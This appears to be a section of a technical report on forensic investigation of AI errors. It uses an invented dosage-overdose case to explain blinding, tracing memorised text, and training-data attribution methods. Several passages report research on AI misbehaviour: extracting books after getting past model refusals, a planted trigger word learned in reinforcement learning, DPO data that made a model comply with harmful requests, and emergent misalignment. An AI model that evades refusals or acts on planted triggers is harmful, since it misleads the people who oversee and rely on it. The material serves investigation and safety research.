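One of the sixty conversations is the patient's, and the other 59 are decoys. The case manager and a pharmacist write the rival explanations: the wrong leaflet, a 5 carried over from milligrams, a slipped decimal place, and "none of these". Analysts could guess which conversation was the patient's if it were the only one with a dose of 5 mL, so many of the decoys should involve a medicine for which 5 mL is correct. Some decoys should also contain a planted fault, such as an altered leaflet, to measure how often the analysts find a cause that is there. The patient's conversation should be cut off before the assistant's apology the next day, which would suggest an answer.

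Suppose the analysts report a carried-over 5 for the patient's conversation, and also for a third of the decoys in which the model did the conversion properly. Even if their method never misses a real case, this finding at most triples the odds of that explanation against its rivals. If they instead tested nine such decoys and had no false alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. With 59 decoys and no false alarms, the upper limit would be 5%. The false-alarm rate may also matter when a court decides whether to admit the evidence.

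Decoys can work in practice. The Houston Forensic Science Center began putting mock cases into its analysts' ordinary work in 2015, and reported that by the end of 2018 the analysts had recognised only 51 of the roughly 900 they had completed.

The analysis plan should name one main set of settings and a range of defensible alternatives, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the main settings. A second team should repeat the work with the same files but without knowing the first team's conclusions. In the Mayfield case, the later FBI examiners knew that a colleague had already declared a fingerprint match, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. If the second team disagrees with the first, the report should include both results. First accounts can also change even when teams don't disagree, as Anthropic's did for its 2026 cyber incidents.

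Investigators should publish the analyses that failed, including abandoned probes, patches with no effect and explanations that the evidence didn't support. A reader who sees only one successful test can't tell how many attempts came before it.

### Cost, and the case for context

If an expert needs an estimated two hours to read each attribution graph, sixty conversations would take one team 120 hours and two teams 240. Running every combination of settings also costs far more on a large commercial model than on GPT-2 small. This much work may be acceptable after a death or a serious injury, but not for every complaint about a wrong answer. For smaller cases, a written plan and a check by one colleague who doesn't know the first conclusion would cost little. The fixed plan and the list of failed analyses probably give the most protection for the money, since they mostly require people to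 write down what they are already doing.

A more serious objection to blinding is that analysts need context. The Kimi case study recommends reading many transcripts by hand because explanations come from doing so. An analyst unfamiliar with teaspoon measures might not think to test whether "5 mL" is a common phrase in the training data. Blinding everybody would reduce the risk of bias but also make the investigation less likely to find the cause.

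Most of this conflict goes away if the people who propose explanations don't also test them. The case manager, the pharmacist and anyone else who knows the file can propose as many as they like, and the blind analysts test them. The analysts still read the whole prompt, because it was the model's input. They aren't told the outcome, which came after the model generated the dose and so can't have influenced it.

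Blinding will sometimes be impossible. Analysts may already know the outcome from the news, or it may be visible in the transcript, as when an agent deleted a company's files. In the second case, decoys can still help if they include agents that deleted files for legitimate reasons. Otherwise investigators can use controls, such as the count of other languages in the case of the Russian replies. If controls are impossible too, dated notes can at least show which conclusions the analysts reached before they learned each fact.

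## Tracing copied text to the training data

Suppose the blind analysts conclude that the wrong leaflet accounts for some of the overdoses and something the model learned in training accounts for the rest. The simplest explanation for the rest is that the model repeated a passage it was trained on. Investigators also need to know whether a model copied its output when it tells a false story about a named person, gives dangerous instructions or prints a copyrighted text. Tracing copied text is easier than finding which examples taught a model a general habit, because investigators can search the training data for the copied words.

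| Method | What the investigator needs | What it returns | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match search | The output and the whole training corpus | Documents containing the same words | Loses a passage when a few words change; finds common phrases |
| Near-duplicate search | A passage and the corpus | Documents with mostly the same words | Can treat a right dose and a wrong dose as the same text |
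| Extraction test | The model and a known passage | Whether the model continues the passage from its opening | Refusals hide memorised text; predictable text passes without copying |
| Membership inference | The model, a passage and usually some comparison models | A score for how likely it is that the passage was in the training data | Weak for single passages and large models |

### Searching the corpus for exact words

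*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a working system for searching the training data of the open OLMo models. For the largest model it covers, the system searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens), including the post-training data.

The search is fast because it uses an index with an entry for every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Each step of a search halves the part of the index that could contain the phrase, so searching 4.6 trillion entries takes about log₂(4.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 42 steps.

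The software takes the model's answer and finds the longest run of words starting at each position that also appears word for word in the corpus. A run cannot continue past a full stop or a line break. The software then scores each run by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data,

score = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ),

and keeps the lowest-scoring runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long and to contain unusual words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how well they match the whole conversation. An average answer of 458 tokens took about 4.5 seconds.

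This can't work on the overdose itself, because "5 mL" would appear in the corpus many times by chance. Suppose one token in 500 is "5" and one in 100,000 is "mL" (invented numbers). The score for "5 mL" is then 2 × 10⁻⁸, so a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens would contain the phrase about 92,000 times even if its words were in random order. A run of ten tokens that each make up a thousandth of the corpus has a score of 10⁻³⁰ and is very unlikely to appear by chance. The investigator therefore has to search for documents that mention the medicine and its strength close to "5 mL".

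Even a long match may not identify a source. An OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the software displayed ten documents containing those words. The software displays at most ten, chosen at random if there are more, so an investigator should also get the total count from the index.

Exact matching also fails when a copy has small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming the variables in pieces of code and searching for the originals. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked, because the new names broke the passages into short pieces that many documents shared.

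### Searching for near-duplicates

Near-duplicate search tolerates small changes. A common method, MinHash, breaks each document into short overlapping phrases, converts every phrase into a number with a scrambling function, and keeps the smallest number. For two documents with phrase sets *A* and *B*, the chance that the smallest numbers agree is

P(agree) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the share of their phrases that they have in common. With 200 different scrambling functions, two documents that share 80% of their phrases should agree on about 160. The software can compare these short lists of numbers instead of the full texts.

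The investigator then needs a threshold for how similar two texts must be to count as copies. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, counted two news articles as near-duplicates if their edit similarity exceeded 0.7, where 1 means identical. About 38,000 of 2.01 million articles had at least one near-duplicate. A wrong dose may barely change this score. Two 50-word paragraphs that differ only in "0.5 mL" and "5 mL" have an edit similarity of 0.98, so a search could return the correct leaflet as a copy of the dangerous advice. Someone therefore has to compare the doses in each match.

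### Testing the model without the corpus

An investigator who doesn't have the corpus can test the model instead. A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode that passage, so that the model gives it a very high probability. A memorised passage is extractable if the model can be made to output it. The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and checks whether it writes the other 50 (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026).

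The test result depends on how the software picks tokens. If a model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90%, it will write all of them in about 0.5% of attempts (0.9⁵⁰) when the software samples at random, but every time when the software always takes the most likely token.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and counted only long stretches that matched the original almost word for word. They recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, both of which complied with a plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers got past the refusals, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1,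 which stopped after the first chapter. Most of their attempts with other books recovered 10% or less.

A refusal can therefore hide memorised text, so a low score doesn't show that a model has memorised nothing. A high score is also limited as evidence in an accident investigation, because it shows that the model can reproduce a passage when given its opening, and a patient who asks about a dose doesn't supply the opening of a forum post.

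Membership inference tries to establish whether a passage was in the training data. In the original method, researchers train "shadow" models that imitate the target, some with the passage and some without, and check which group the target's behaviour resembles more. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), the signal weakens as models grow and see each text fewer times. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied one of the strongest versions to models with up to a billion parameters. It worked better than guessing, but in practical settings it ranked a random training passage above a random passage from outside the training data less than 70% of the time.

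This might help a patient's lawyer decide whether to ask a court for the training data, but it is too weak to support a finding. An investigator who has the data can search it for the copied text.

### Why a match is not yet a cause

A training document that matches the output may have had no influence on it. Investigators first need to rule out that the text came from the prompt, because many of the leaflets and web pages that the clinic's software fetches are probably also in the training data. If the passage appears in the logged input, the model may have copied it from there.

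The passage may also be common. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". That exact sentence may be in the training data, but the model would probably write the name anyway because it is a standard placeholder. They count a continuation *s* of an opening *p* as memorised only if

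P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n,

where P(s) is the average probability of the same continuation after thousands of random openings, and *m* and *n* are thresholds. In the largest models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual test labels as memorised failed this one. The 90% comes from names of four tokens, which are often those of famous people or places. Even among 100-token passages known to occur only once in the training data, about 40% of those that passed the usual test failed the new one.

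Models can also complete a passage word for word when it was not in their training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, collected the 50-token sequences it could complete word for word, deleted them from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some had near-duplicates that the filter missed, and others followed a pattern, such as counting. A stricter filter that also deleted partial matches reduced the figure to about 1%. In a similar experiment with a billion-parameter model, described in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the new model still completed more than 60% of the deleted sequences.

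The 1% figure is as important as the 40% figure because it suggests that when a model repeats a long, unpredictable passage, related text was almost certainly in its training data, though not necessarily the document the investigator found.

### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues defined a measure that depends on what happens without the document. The counterfactual memorisation of a training document *x* is

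mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x).

Accuracy here is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly. The researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2 million documents. Comparing just two models that differ in one document doesn't work well, because training runs also differ by chance. Each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from about 300, so the researchers could score every document with the same 400 models. An old press release in capital letters scored 0.65, while a stock-market notice based on a template scored 0.04 because the models could predict it from similar notices.

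An investigator usually needs a variant that the researchers call counterfactual influence. It measures how a training document *x* changes the model's performance on a different text *x′*, such as the harmful output:

infl(x ⇒ x′) = (average accuracy on x′ with x) − (average accuracy on x′ without x).

Most texts received almost no influence from any single document. The strongest pairs were nearly identical news stories.

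The table shows how removal distinguishes between the possible explanations. Each number is an invented probability that a model writes a particular harmful passage.

| Explanation | As deployed | One copy removed from training | All copies removed from training | Passage removed from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from one rare document | 90% | 5% | 5% | Not in the prompt |
| Copied from a text with many copies | 90% | 90% | 5% | Not in the prompt |
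| Copied from the prompt | 90% | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Common phrase, or one the model could compose | 90% | 90% | 88% | Not in the prompt |

The second row can mislead when a text has many copies. Among documents that had near-duplicates, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that the more copies a document had, the lower its memorisation score tended to be (correlation −0.39). An investigator who removes one of 200 copies could wrongly rule out the text as a cause, so investigators need to group copies and remove them together.

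Nobody is likely to train a large commercial model 400 times for one investigation. The small models also read their data 60 times, far more often than commercial models usually do, which makes them memorise more. Tiwari and colleagues' ratio takes less compute because it needs only the finished model and some training text. In a test on 50 passages with a small model, its correlation with counterfactual memorisation was 0.71, so it is better for ranking passages that may have been memorised than for proving that a particular one was. They also validated it only on models without post-training. For the clinic's assistant, that would mean testing the pretrained checkpoint, if the developer kept it.

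### What courts have accepted

Copyright cases have produced most of the court findings on memorised text. In November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich ruled on a claim against two OpenAI companies by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes GEMA's argument that OpenAI's chatbot reproduced large parts of lyrics by nine well-known authors in response to simple queries. OpenAI accepted that its models could repeat training text unintentionally, according to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), but said the models learned only patterns and the output depended on what the user typed.

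The court accepted that the lyrics were reproducibly contained in models 4 and 4o. It treated both the stored lyrics and the chatbot's output as copies under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). It held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the output because the prompts were simple. The court rejected a separate claim that the chatbot had harmed the authors by attributing altered lyrics to them. That claim is the part of the case closest to a false statement about a person. An appeal is pending.

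GEMA's later case against the music generator Suno used a better-controlled test. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* reports that GEMA entered the lyrics, style and title of six songs but no melody, harmony or rhythm. Only the music was in dispute, so the prompt could not have supplied the disputed material. The court recognised the original songs in the results and ruled out coincidence because the songs were long and complex. That reasoning fits the retraining experiments fairly well for a whole song, but it would be much weaker for a short phrase such as a dose.

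US courts have ruled on different evidence. In June 2025, two California judges found that training on books was fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Ahmed and colleagues point out that neither group of authors had shown substantial extraction of their books. The rulings therefore don't show that the models had memorised nothing. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with the *Bartz* authors, which a judge approved in July 2026, does not release claims about AI outputs, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026).

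In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers alleged that a coding assistant had produced "essentially verbatim" copies of their work without the licence terms. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their claim that the assistant had removed those terms. Mondaq's *AI Learning Or AI Copying?* explains that the court relied on the programmers' own description of the system as predicting new code from learned patterns. Nobody had tested the model at that stage, so the decision does not rule out that it had memorised the code.

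In the *Mosaic LLM* litigation in California, the two sides dispute a method of testing for memorisation. The plaintiffs are authors, and their expert used ChatGPT to judge whether a model had memorised their works. Mealey's *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (2026) reports the defendants' argument that repeating a chatbot's answers doesn't make someone an expert, while the plaintiffs say that using a language model for testing is no reason to exclude him. The court scheduled a 30 October 2026 hearing on the defendants' request for summary judgment, according to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026). Music publishers are also suing Anthropic over lyrics. *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 21 October, the judge seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude could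 be fair use.

No court in these cases seems to have asked whether the model would have written the text without the disputed document. In copyright law, a close match to a long and distinctive work may be enough, since the defendant trained the model on it. A match is weaker evidence for someone investigating an overdose, who has to explain two common words.

### The forum post in the dosage case

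Suppose a search finds a forum post in which someone with the same prescription and the same 10 mg per mL bottle asks how much to take, and another user replies "5 mL" (these numbers are invented). The investigator found the post by searching for the wrong dose, so they should run several checks before calling it the source.

- **Was the post in the data this model read?** The investigator should confirm this from the training manifest, because the developer may have filtered the post out after collecting it.
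- **Was it in the prompt?** The log of retrieved documents will show whether the clinic's software fetched it.
- **How many posts give each dose?** If 40 documents answer the question and 31 give 0.5 mL, the investigator has to explain why the model followed the other nine. If seven of those nine are copies of one post, there are only three independent sources.
- **Does the model know the post?** The investigator can give the pretrained checkpoint the post's text up to the dose. If it writes "5 mL" with a probability of 60%, compared with 4% on average after other dosing questions, the ratio is 15. A ratio of 1.2 would suggest that "5 mL" is just a common answer.
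- **Does the answer follow the post or the prescription?** With the leaflet removed and the prescription changed to 3 mg, a model repeating the post should still write "5 mL", while a model that carries numbers over from milligrams should write "3 mL". Changing the medicine's name should also reduce the overdoses if the model is repeating a post about that medicine.
- **Do the overdoses stop without the post?** The developer would have to remove every copy and retrain, perhaps from a checkpoint saved before the model read the first one. It should do this several times with and without the post, because training runs differ by chance.

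The last check should use the prompt without the leaflet, which still produced about 18 overdoses in a thousand runs in the earlier example. Such a count typically varies by about four in either direction by chance, so a fall to 15 would mean little, but a fall to 2 in every retrained model would be strong evidence that the post was the source.

If the model gives 3 mL for a 3 mg prescription and the overdoses continue after it is retrained without the post, the post was probably not the source. Deleting it from the next model's training data would then do little to protect patients, because the model probably learned to reuse the mg number as the mL number from many documents, none of which need contain the wrong dose.

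## Tracing a learned disposition to the training data

A disposition is a learned tendency that appears across many inputs, such as the dosage model's habit of reusing the number of milligrams as the number of millilitres. If the model learned this habit from thousands of scattered documents, an investigator can't trace it by searching for a particular passage. The investigator has to estimate how much each training example contributed to the habit, whatever words the example contains.

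Retraining the model once for each training example, with that example left out, would measure how much each one contributed to a disposition, but this takes too much compute for a whole training set. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing an example.

### Deriving the influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how far one data point can move an estimate, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, derive the formula by changing the weight of one example slightly. Suppose that training finds the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over *n* examples,

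L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ).

Now count one example *z* slightly more than the others, by a small amount ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ). The best weights now depend on ε. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z, θ*) = 0,  so  dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. One example can move the weights a long way in a flat direction, but barely at all in a sharply curved one, because the other examples hold them in place.

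Let *f* be the output under investigation, such as the logit for "5" minus the logit for "0". Then

influence(z) = df/dε = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

The influence formula combines the gradient of the output *f*, the inverse curvature matrix and the gradient of the loss on a training example z. Removing z from the n training examples changes its weight by −1/n, so *f* should change by about −influence(z)/n.

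### A regression small enough to check

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a tiny model predicts the volume of medicine from the prescription, using two parameters *a* and *b*:

volume = a + b × (milligrams − 5).

The model has five training examples, for prescriptions of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 mg. Four give the correct volumes for a 10 mg per mL medicine: 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 mL. The example for 6 mg wrongly gives 6 mL. Minimising the average of half the squared error gives a = 1.58 and b = 0.64, so the model outputs 1.58 mL for a patient prescribed 5 mg.

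The output *f* is the prediction for 5 mg, which equals *a*, so ∇f = (1, 0). For the wrong example, the model predicts 2.22 mL, which is 3.78 mL below the label, and the gradient of the loss is (−3.78, −3.78). The Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, so H⁻¹∇ℓ = (−3.78, −1.89). The influence is 3.78, and removing the example should lower the prediction by 3.78 / 5 ≈ 0.76 mL.

| | Predicted volume for 5 mg |
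|---|---|
| Trained on all five examples | 1.58 mL |
| Estimate without the wrong example | 0.82 mL |
| Retrained without the wrong example | 0.50 mL |

The estimate has the right sign but is only 70% of the real fall of 1.08 mL, because removing a fifth of the data is a large change. In a linear regression, the estimate equals the true change multiplied by (1 − *h*), where *h* is the example's leverage, meaning how strongly it pulls the fit towards itself, and is 0.3 here. The leverages add up to the number of parameters, two here, so with 1,000 examples the average would be 0.002 and the estimate would usually be almost exact.

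### What a large model gives up

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, or about 200 exabytes at 4 bytes each, which is too large to store or invert. Researchers either replace it with something smaller or use methods that don't need it.

| Method | How it scores an example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | Influence formula, with each layer's curvature approximated by a product of two small matrices | Most of the detail in the curvature |
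| TrackStar | Influence formula, with curvature estimated from how compressed gradients vary together | True second derivatives |
| Gradient similarity | Compares the example's gradient with the output's | Curvature altogether |
| Training-trajectory methods | Follow a small change through the recorded training steps | Need the data order and checkpoints, and errors accumulate |
| Probe-based ranking | Compares the example with the behaviour in activation space | Any direct estimate of what retraining would do |

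The derivation also assumes that the weights are at a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train large models that far, and that the usual fixes to the curvature matrix change what the formula estimates. Even retraining the model is an unreliable way to check the estimate for a single document, because the document's effect may be smaller than the random differences between training runs.

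### Whether the top-scoring examples have the property

Influence scores help an investigator only if the highest-scoring training examples are related to the behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose four grammatical patterns, such as the one that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". For each pattern, they trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences containing that pattern. For test sentences that only the first model got right, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training examples contained the pattern.

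In the largest model, the share reached 86% for the "there are" pattern, about 50% for two others, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, such as which country a capital city belongs to, it was at most 35%. Most of the sentences that the K-FAC method ranked highest for facts mentioned the city or the country but not both.

The other high-scoring sentences were often loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But some were very short fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", that got too much weight because the researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length. An ordinary keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, so the gradient-based method did worse despite using more computation, at least on a pattern that depends on a few fixed words.

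For two of the four patterns, the ranking worked well only when the researchers subtracted an example's influence on the wrong sentence from its influence on the right one. The dosage investigator can also compare the right and wrong answers, because a pharmacist can supply the correct dose. Ranking examples by their influence on "5 mL" alone would probably return a lot of general text about measuring medicine. Subtracting their influence on "0.5 mL" should return examples more specific to the mistake.

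Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions may pick out the wrong data and lead to "unwarranted blame". They used one training run per condition and one family of small models, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial assistant.

Other researchers test their methods by planting training examples that the methods should find. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, mixed a small set of harmful examples into ordinary fine-tuning data for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For Llama 2 7B, about 6 of the 100 examples that a classic influence function ranked highest were planted. Their own method, which compares activations and the gradients of the loss with respect to those activations, ranked more than 99 planted examples in the top 100.

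That is a big gap, but planted data is easy to find. The harmful examples resembled one another and the test prompts, and looked nothing like the ordinary data around them, so any method that detects resemblance should do well. In a real investigation, the examples that caused the failure may not resemble it at all. The study also didn't retrain the models without the top-ranked examples.

### How far the methods agree

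*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods belong to four families, which rely on gradients, the model's activations and attention, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. Methods in different families ranked the same training examples very differently. When the researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two examples a method from another family would rank higher, they were usually right less than 65% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

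Attribution methods from the same family can rank training examples differently. Gradient similarity and the influence formula both start from gradients, but the correlation between their full rankings was negligible. Each was still fairly good at predicting which of two examples the other would select.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want, even after other methods had given negative results. In the dosage case, the developer might prefer a method that traces the failure to a public forum, while the patient's lawyer might prefer one that traces it to dialogues the developer wrote, and both could cite published work. The study didn't retrain any models to find out which ranking was right, so it gives no neutral basis for choosing between the methods.

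As with circuit analysis, the investigator should choose the method in advance. The report should give the results from at least one method in each family, and say so if only one family implicates a set of documents.

### Following the training run

Trajectory methods don't assume that training reached a minimum. They start from the step at which the model read an example and ask how the weights would have differed if that step had left the example out. Each later step then changes the difference a little. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the estimated change in the loss on a test example is

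η ∇ℓ(test) · (I − ηH) ⋯ (I − ηH) ∇ℓ(z),

with one factor (I − ηH) for every later step, and *H* recomputed at each.

Developers of large models almost always use a different rule, AdamW, which adjusts the size of each weight's update using its recent gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that this mismatch was a major source of error. They checked the estimates against real reruns in which they removed an example from one step and kept everything else the same. On Llama 3.2-1B, the rank correlation with the reruns was between 0.16 and 0.33 for the usual formula, depending on the learning rate, and between 0.28 and 0.67 for a version rewritten for AdamW. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates put the examples in exactly the right order.)

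The estimates got worse with higher learning rates and with more steps between the example and the end of training. An investigator should therefore trust them more for the last stage of fine-tuning than for something the model trained on early. The reruns also measure only the effect of leaving a document out of one step, while the investigator needs to know the effect of never using it. These can differ because a model may train on a document, or copies of it, many times.

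### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training examples, which makes attribution harder. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a behavior with a known cause. The model generated four answers to each prompt, and the training method rewarded those that scored better than the rest of the group. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, some answers received a bonus if they contained the made-up word "QZXBT". The model learned to produce this word when a prompt contained another made-up word, "frobnitz".

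About 9% of all the answers had received the bonus, compared with around 40% of the answers that the attribution methods ranked highest. Ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, with no reference to the behaviour, did about as well. This is because a group of answers produces no update if they all score the same, and the scores differed because of the bonus. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned anything, but none could pick out the responsible answers within those steps.

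Scoring each answer separately didn't give a stable result either. On one trained model, a method scored 0.62 at separating answers that contained the word from those that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.53 on new answers from the same model. Nautiyal had to generate new answers because the training logs contained only hashes of the originals, which is a good reason for developers to keep the text of their rollouts.

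The boosted answers did contribute to the model's use of the planted word, even though the rankings missed them. In earlier runs with a closely matched set-up, Nautiyal retrained without those answers, and the share of test prompts that triggered the word fell by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect. This is a single-author study with one planted word, but it shows that an attribution method can miss a cause that retraining reveals.

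### Retraining on what the ranking found

Luo and colleagues used retraining to test influence functions on abstention, a model's disposition to decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They scored the fine-tuning data of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and selected the 2.5% of examples at each end of the ranking. Then they retrained the models with those examples deleted or counted twice.

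Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged abstention had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes increased abstention, when it should have reduced it if the scores were right. Rewriting the answers in those examples so that the assistant abstained worked much better than deleting them, and better than rewriting random examples.

The rewriting result can help a developer repair a model, but it is much weaker evidence of what caused the fault, because rewriting teaches the model something new. In one test, rewriting answers to discourage the model from refusing harmful requests cut its refusal rate on one benchmark from 79% to 33% when the examples came from one end of the influence ranking, and to 35% when they were chosen at random.

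In July 2026 Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reported similar trouble with broad habits of OLMo models, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of a question or telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the fine-tuning examples that showed the habit and retrained, but most of the habits barely changed. One reader tried to replicate the bold-type result and found that removing bold type from the right examples did reduce the habit, though the attempt was quick and used an AI model. The habits may also have been present before fine-tuning, in which case filtering the fine-tuning data would do little.

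### A proper test: OLMo 2 7B

The best available example of an attribution that was later checked involves a fault nobody planted. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage of post-training that uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the "accepted" answer more likely than the "rejected" one. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Ordinary safety tests would miss the problem because they would use the request without the added instruction.

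The DPO data consisted of 378,341 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all of them, using the checkpoint from before DPO. For each pair *d*, they averaged the activations at layer 20 over the tokens of each answer and took the difference,

v(d) = average activation(accepted) − average activation(rejected).

Each pair's vector is a difference that roughly gives the direction in which the pair pushes the model. The researchers computed the same kind of difference between harmful answers and refusals for 150 prompts that triggered the fault, and averaged the results into one vector. They scored each pair by the cosine similarity between its vector and this average.

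Many of the top-ranked pairs had reversed labels. The user had asked for something harmful, and the accepted answer complied while the rejected one refused. The dataset's makers had collected answers from 20 models and used GPT-4o to choose the best, and evidently it sometimes chose the harmful one.

Xiao and Aranguri then tested the ranking by either removing the top pairs or switching their labels so that the refusal became the accepted answer. After each change, they retrained from the earlier checkpoint and sampled 100 answers to each of 120 prompts. For comparison, they did the same with pairs chosen at random, by gradient similarity, and by a language model that judged how toxic each answer was. Without any change to the data, the harmful-response rate was 7.63%.

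| Change to the data | Random pairs | Gradients | Probe | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 pairs | 6.78% | 3.75% | 5.13% | 3.48% |
| Remove 12,000 pairs | 8.18% | 3.10% | 3.30% | 3.90% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs | 6.67% | 5.78% | 2.86% | 3.61% |
| Switch labels of 30,000 pairs | 4.96% | 2.51% | 1.66% | 3.73% |
| Cost of ranking every pair | None | $320 | $30 | $500 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by 63%, and switching the labels on those pairs cut harmful responses by 78%. Removing the pairs did not measurably harm the model's performance in mathematics or at following instructions, but switching the labels lowered its mathematics score from 72.5% to about 68%.

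In the random column, switching labels also lowered the harmful rate, to 4.96%, probably because it weakened everything DPO had taught the model. So only about 3.3 points of the probe's 6-point fall came from choosing the right pairs. Removing random pairs gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, which suggests that differences of a point or so between retrained models may be chance. The published error margins cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. At 3,000 pairs, gradients and the language-model judge both did better than the probe, so the probe's advantage depends on how much data the developer changes.

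Xiao and Aranguri also traced the fault to the models that wrote the answers. They removed every pair whose accepted answer came from the four most over-represented models, and the harmful rate fell to 2.33%, or 1.17% when they chose the four models with a variant of the probe. For an investigator, this may be more practical than a list of 30,000 pairs, because it gives the developer specific models to check.

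The harmful rate was still 2.86% after the removal, so over a third of the fault remained. The study covers only one behaviour in one model family, and nobody has shown that the method works for other kinds of training. But it includes everything an investigator needs before calling an attribution causal: a ranking, a change to the data, a retrained model, a measured rate and a random control.

### Why dispositions resist tracing

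The OLMo fault was easier to trace than many, because the training pairs responsible for it resembled the behaviour. Other dispositions come from data about a different subject. In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Another case is the model described earlier that OpenAI trained on inaccurate health information.

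Betley and colleagues also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a security class, and it did not become broadly harmful. So the code alone wasn't the cause. The model that did become harmful seems to have learned from what its examples implied about the assistant. A search for training text that resembles the harmful answers would probably return villains' speeches from novels and miss the insecure code examples.

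Comparing checkpoints from before and after the fine-tuning would quickly show which dataset was responsible. Determining which examples in that dataset mattered, or how they interacted with what the model had already learned, is much harder. Nautiyal describes 2026 work by Vetter and colleagues that linked emergent misalignment to documents that activate "persona" features, but notes that they established only a correlation. Nautiyal also cites a finding that reinforcement learning can amplify emergent misalignment even when the rewards look harmless.

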